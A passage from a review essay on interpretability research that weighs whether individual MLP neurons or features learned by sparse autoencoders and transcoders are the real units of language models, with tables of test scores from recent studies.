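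inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, a pseudonymous post, allowed the same 2.9% rise in loss in 23 open models and counted the neurons each one had to keep. Larger models needed a smaller share but a larger number. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5% between the smallest and the largest model, while the number rose from about 14,000 per token to about 286,000. In Goodfire's own test model, the share under Goodfire's rule rises from 7.8% to about 18% once the count includes an expert that is always active and that Tigges and colleagues had left alone.

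These counts make it hard to briefly describe everything a model does with a token. But they are not evidence that the neurons are polysemantic, because a large model might have more neurons with narrow functions and use more of them at once.

*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* tests both decompositions by replacing MLP layers of Gemma 3 4B with either transcoders or the layers' own most active neurons. The neurons alone did badly. After the researchers trained a linear map to correct the pruned output, the neurons preserved the model's predictions better than transcoders did, although transcoders still reproduced the layer's output vector more accurately. The researchers infer that some of what transcoders learn improves the match to that vector without affecting the model's behaviour. In circuits for individual prompts, however, one family of transcoders replaced the model better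 than neurons did when the researchers kept 10 to 100 units.

### How readable the units are

*Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* applies a standard set of tests for SAEs to ordinary neurons. The table gives four of its results for a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B, with a random-weights control in the last column.

| Test | SAE | Transcoder | All neurons | Ten strongest neurons per token | Random weights |
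|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does a written description predict when the unit is active? | 0.782 | 0.790 | 0.710 | 0.772 | 0.679 |
| Can a few units identify a known property of new text? | 0.846 | 0.854 | 0.827 | 0.768 | 0.798 |
| Does one simple concept split over several units? (lower is better) | 0.087 | 0.025 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.007 |
| Can researchers separate two correlated properties, such as gender and profession? | 0.170 | 0.104 | 0.041 | 0.045 | 0.004 |

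The researchers see no substantial difference between neurons and SAEs. That is fair for the written descriptions when only each token's strongest neurons are kept. It is less fair for the last row, where SAEs scored about four times as high as neurons, though the researchers found this test very unstable. The random control raises doubts about the first two rows. A network with random weights scored 0.679 for descriptions, only slightly below the trained neurons, and identified properties of text better than the ten strongest trained neurons did. Much of each score in those rows must therefore come from patterns in the text that survive random weights.

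One of the researchers also judged 50 neurons, 50 SAE features and 50 transcoder features by the ten passages that most activated each one, without knowing where each came from. The researcher rated 36 of the neurons, 35 of the SAE features and 23 of the transcoder features "uninterpretable". Transcoders did better mainly because more of their features responded to surface patterns such as a particular word. All three had a similar number of units that responded to broader concepts, between 8 and 11.

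It is hard to reconcile an audit that finds 72% of neurons uninterpretable with one that finds about 90% have one main job. The models differ in size and age. The auditor who judged the 50 neurons had only ten passages for each and did not separate the signs, while Goodfire did separate them and used better tools. Cammarata's definition of one job is also generous. Nobody has yet applied both procedures to the same neurons, which would show how much each difference matters. inneratom-ai has announced a labelling study to test the 90% claim.

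Tigges and colleagues tried to make such judgements more objective by testing predictions. AI agents wrote a description of each neuron from experiments, and a separate model used the description to guess whether the neuron would be active in a passage. It was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text. This test is easy because most random passages are unrelated to the neuron's topic, and using passages on neighbouring topics would make it harder. In a more demanding test, the researchers removed a neuron and replaced its strong activations with ones predicted from the description, which repaired 73% of the damage that could be repaired. They concede that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

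*Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026), another pseudonymous post, raises the question of what text these results depend on. Interpretability is supposed to help people anticipate how models behave in unfamiliar situations, so the post proposes testing the descriptions on gibberish, jailbreak prompts and patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt.

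*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* reports that neurons were about as easy to interpret as transcoder features at their strongest activations, but clearly harder when judged across their whole range of activations. Neurons were also poor at detecting very specific concepts. For each of 1,500 two-word phrases, the researchers found the unit that best detected the phrase, then checked whether the passage that activated that unit most contained it. It did in 75.6% of cases for transcoder features and almost never for neurons. In a large mixture-of-experts model, Gemma 4 26B A4B, the figure for neurons was 20.1%.

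### What a neuron writes

Most of these tests examine what activates a neuron. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), published by Anthropic, examines what a neuron contributes to the output. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds "John" to the output for both a question about a password-cracking tool (John the Ripper) and one about the author of a Gospel (John). The neuron looks polysemantic if judged only by these inputs.

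In the sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. If superposition made a neuron serve two unrelated concepts that need different outputs, its single output vector would have to mix the two, and each concept would bring along some of the other. The finding suggests that such mixing is rare, at least among effects strong enough to show up when researchers translate the vector into concepts. Superposition could still spread a concept over many weak effects that this kind of readout would miss.

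Shone and Dunlap also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. These neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact, so a fact can be distributed and still be readable neuron by neuron. Earlier researchers had treated the need to change many neurons as a reason to give up on neurons. A second post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), reports that selected neurons steered models about as well as trained methods. The selected neurons detected harmful text better than keyword search but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

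### Transcoder features that match neurons

A transcoder isn't trained to recover neurons, so it would be unlikely to find them again if they were the wrong units. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* looks for *neuron features*, transcoder features whose read and write directions both nearly match those of one pole of a neuron. The researchers required a cosine similarity of at least 0.6 or 0.7 for both directions (1 means identical directions and 0 means a right angle).

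Across 13 published transcoders, neuron features were a minority of the dictionary but accounted for around half or more of all feature activations in late layers. In the Gemma 3 family, their share of late-layer activations rose from 57.9% in the smallest model to 82.8% in the largest. Neuron features were much rarer in early layers.

The 2025 comparison of neurons with SAEs seems to contradict this. It also matched transcoder features to neurons, and reported that 66% of them resembled no neuron (cosine similarity below 0.3), while only 3.2% were close copies. But it counted each feature once, required a similarity of 0.9 for a copy, and looked at a middle layer. The 2026 study weighted features by how often they are active, and neuron features are on average more than ten times as active as the others. Most features in a dictionary can therefore be unlike any neuron while most of the activity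 in late layers comes from copies of neurons.

Neuron features also account for most of the transcoder's computation that can be traced to the original layer. In one layer of Gemma 3 4B, the alignment between the Jacobians of the transcoder and the MLP (how their outputs respond to small input changes) was about 0.3. It was the same for neuron features alone, and about 0.05 for all the other features together. Lindsey and colleagues' approach to addition also fits this pattern. Transcoders trained on Llama contain copies of many of the 28 addition neurons that Feucht and colleagues found, and removing the contributions of those copies lowered accuracy on sums from 94.3% to 30.6%.

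The overlap supports transcoders as well as neurons, because it shows that a method with no access to the neurons can find many of them. But it counts against the claim that a transcoder's other features are equally real. Those features may still be useful. When Gemma 3 4B translates the Russian word for "red", three polysemantic neurons in layer 22 are active, and no neuron represents red alone. The transcoder has features for red that each combine two to four neurons. The researchers treat this as preliminary evidence that real polysemanticity exists and that transcoders can resolve it.

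### A model whose units are known

Nobody knows the true units of an ordinary language model, so none of these comparisons can show which method is right. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) built a five-layer model that generates simple children's stories and whose true units are known. Each MLP layer has 8,192 neurons, but only the eight most active contribute to the layer's output, so every output is a sum of eight known vectors.

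The restriction made the neurons much easier to interpret. Using written descriptions of the neurons to classify new passages gave an accuracy of 0.866, compared with 0.605 for an ordinary model that predicts text equally well and 0.5 for guessing. An ordinary model with the same number of neurons reached only 0.667, so the improvement came from the sparsity, not the extra width.

Korznikov and colleagues then trained an SAE and a transcoder on the middle layer, each with 8,192 features and eight active at a time. For every true neuron, they found the learned feature whose output vector was closest. The average cosine similarity was 0.709 for the transcoder and 0.465 for the SAE. The transcoder also scored higher at other sparsity levels and with other variants of the two methods.

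Neither score is high. A cosine of 0.709 corresponds to an angle of 45 degrees, and 0.465 to 62 degrees. The best match among 8,192 random directions in this model's 256-dimensional stream would have a cosine of around 0.24. Both scores are well above that, so the two methods learned something about the neurons, but their typical match was still far from exact even under ideal conditions, with the right number of features and sparsity. That weakens the case for treating the features of any SAE as a model's actual units.

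The researchers forced neurons to be the right units in this model, so the experiment doesn't show that they are the right units in ordinary models. The experiment's second part supports superposition. When Korznikov and colleagues trained an ordinary dense MLP layer to imitate the sparse one, each dense neuron mixed about 150 of the sparse neurons. Compression can therefore produce the arbitrary mixtures that Cammarata says are rare. It is less clear whether a dense layer trained directly on text would do the same, because this one had to copy a computation designed for a much wider layer.

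### Two checks on learned features

A decomposition method should not yield interpretable features when the network has none. But Heap and colleagues reported in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025) that SAEs trained on networks with random weights also yield features that look interpretable. Those networks had learned no concepts or circuits, so the features must reflect the text. For example, a layer with random weights still preserves information about which words are present, and an SAE can recover it.

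This weakens the argument that SAE features must be real because people can understand them. It does not show that the features of trained networks are unreal, since a trained network also has to carry information about its input. To defend a feature, researchers have to intervene on it and show that the network uses it. The same control applies to neurons, and the table above suggests that scores for written descriptions pass it only narrowly.

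The second check is whether two attempts produce the same dictionary. Leask and colleagues, in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025), compared SAEs of different sizes and found that larger ones contained information missing from smaller ones, so the small dictionaries were incomplete. They also trained an SAE on the directions that another SAE had learned. It broke many of these directions into smaller parts, so the original SAE's features were not basic units either. A feature for Einstein, for instance, split into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person".

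Changing only the random starting point causes similar trouble. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* reports how many learned features were shared within pairs of transcoders that differed only in their starting points.

| Features in each transcoder | Features found in both | Of these, neuron features |
|---|---|---|
| About 32,000 | 9,800 | 7,600 |
| About 256,000 | 20,400 | 12,600 |
| About 1 million | 22,000 | 10,500 |

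Only about 22,000 of a million features recurred, which is close to the number of poles of the layer's neurons (20,480). Roughly half of the recurring features were neuron features, which leaves up to 11,500 stable features that do not copy any single neuron. The researchers did not establish what these features are, but this group is the best place to look for concepts in superposition.

The training objective doesn't determine which features a transcoder learns. When a transcoder's features were initialized at neuron directions, 92% still resembled a neuron after training, compared with 11% when they were initialized at random. Both versions reached the same loss. A transcoder's score therefore can't show whether the features should be neurons, just as a perfect IIA could not distinguish between the alignment maps for XOR.

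Defenders of learned features can reply that a dictionary doesn't have to be unique to be useful. Leask and colleagues themselves suggest choosing the size of an SAE to suit the task. "Einstein" and "scientist" can both be accurate at different levels of detail, and description length offers one way to choose the level. This is a reasonable defence of SAEs as tools, but anyone who uses it gives up the stronger claim that SAEs recover the list of concepts the network itself uses.

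### Where the two accounts conflict

Some of the disagreement disappears once it is clear which part of the network is meant. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects superposition in the residual stream but not among MLP neurons. The stream has no privileged basis and has to carry the outputs of every layer, so the need for compression is much greater there. Linsefors argues that computing with overlapping features in the MLP layers as well would create too much interference. As further evidence, Linsefors notes that when Bushnaq and colleagues split a language model's weights into simple pieces, the MLP layers used fewer pieces than they have neurons.

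The residual stream would contain overlapping directions even if every neuron had exactly one function. An MLP layer of GPT-2 small has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so the neurons' output vectors can't all be at right angles to one another. A researcher can therefore use neurons to describe MLP layers and SAEs to describe the stream without contradiction.

The two accounts conflict over concepts that have no neuron of their own, such as "red" in layer 22 of Gemma. If the feature account is right, the network treats a particular combination of neurons as a unit, which later components respond to. If the neuron account is right, each neuron makes its own readable contribution, and "red" is only the answer that several contributions happen to support. Cammarata made this kind of objection to the old car circuit, arguing that the combination existed but nothing used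 it.

An intervention could distinguish the two accounts if they implied different side effects. Tigges and colleagues describe a neuron that mainly concerns Colorado but has a rare second mode for tornadoes. Suppose a transcoder had a separate tornado feature that drew on this neuron and a few others. On the feature account, removing that feature's direction from the layer's output should harm predictions about tornadoes but not about Colorado, whereas setting the neuron to zero should harm both. On the neuron account, removing the feature should be no more selective than setting its neurons to zero, since the feature only summarizes them.

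To be convincing, the experiment would need to test many such features, chosen in advance, and include moderate activations, where neurons are hardest to interpret. The features should recur when researchers retrain the transcoder but match no single neuron. Random combinations of the same neurons would serve as a baseline. If the features gave cleaner control than both the single neurons and the random combinations, the layer would contain superposition that the network uses. Otherwise, neurons would be the better description of that layer.

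*Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* includes the nearest existing test, which checks whether researchers can change one attribute of something, such as the continent a model assigns to Japan, without changing others, such as its capital. The other attributes stayed the same at least 94% of the time with every method. But the edits changed the intended attribute only about 1% of the time with neurons or transcoder features and 0.2% with SAE features, so the other attributes stayed the same mostly because the edits did nothing. This test can't show which account is better until the edits reliably change their target.

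Which account fits better may also vary with depth. The neuron account is most likely to hold in late layers, where transcoders consist mostly of copies of neurons. Transcoders in early layers contain few such copies, possibly because the neurons there are more polysemantic, although the number also depends on how researchers train the transcoders.
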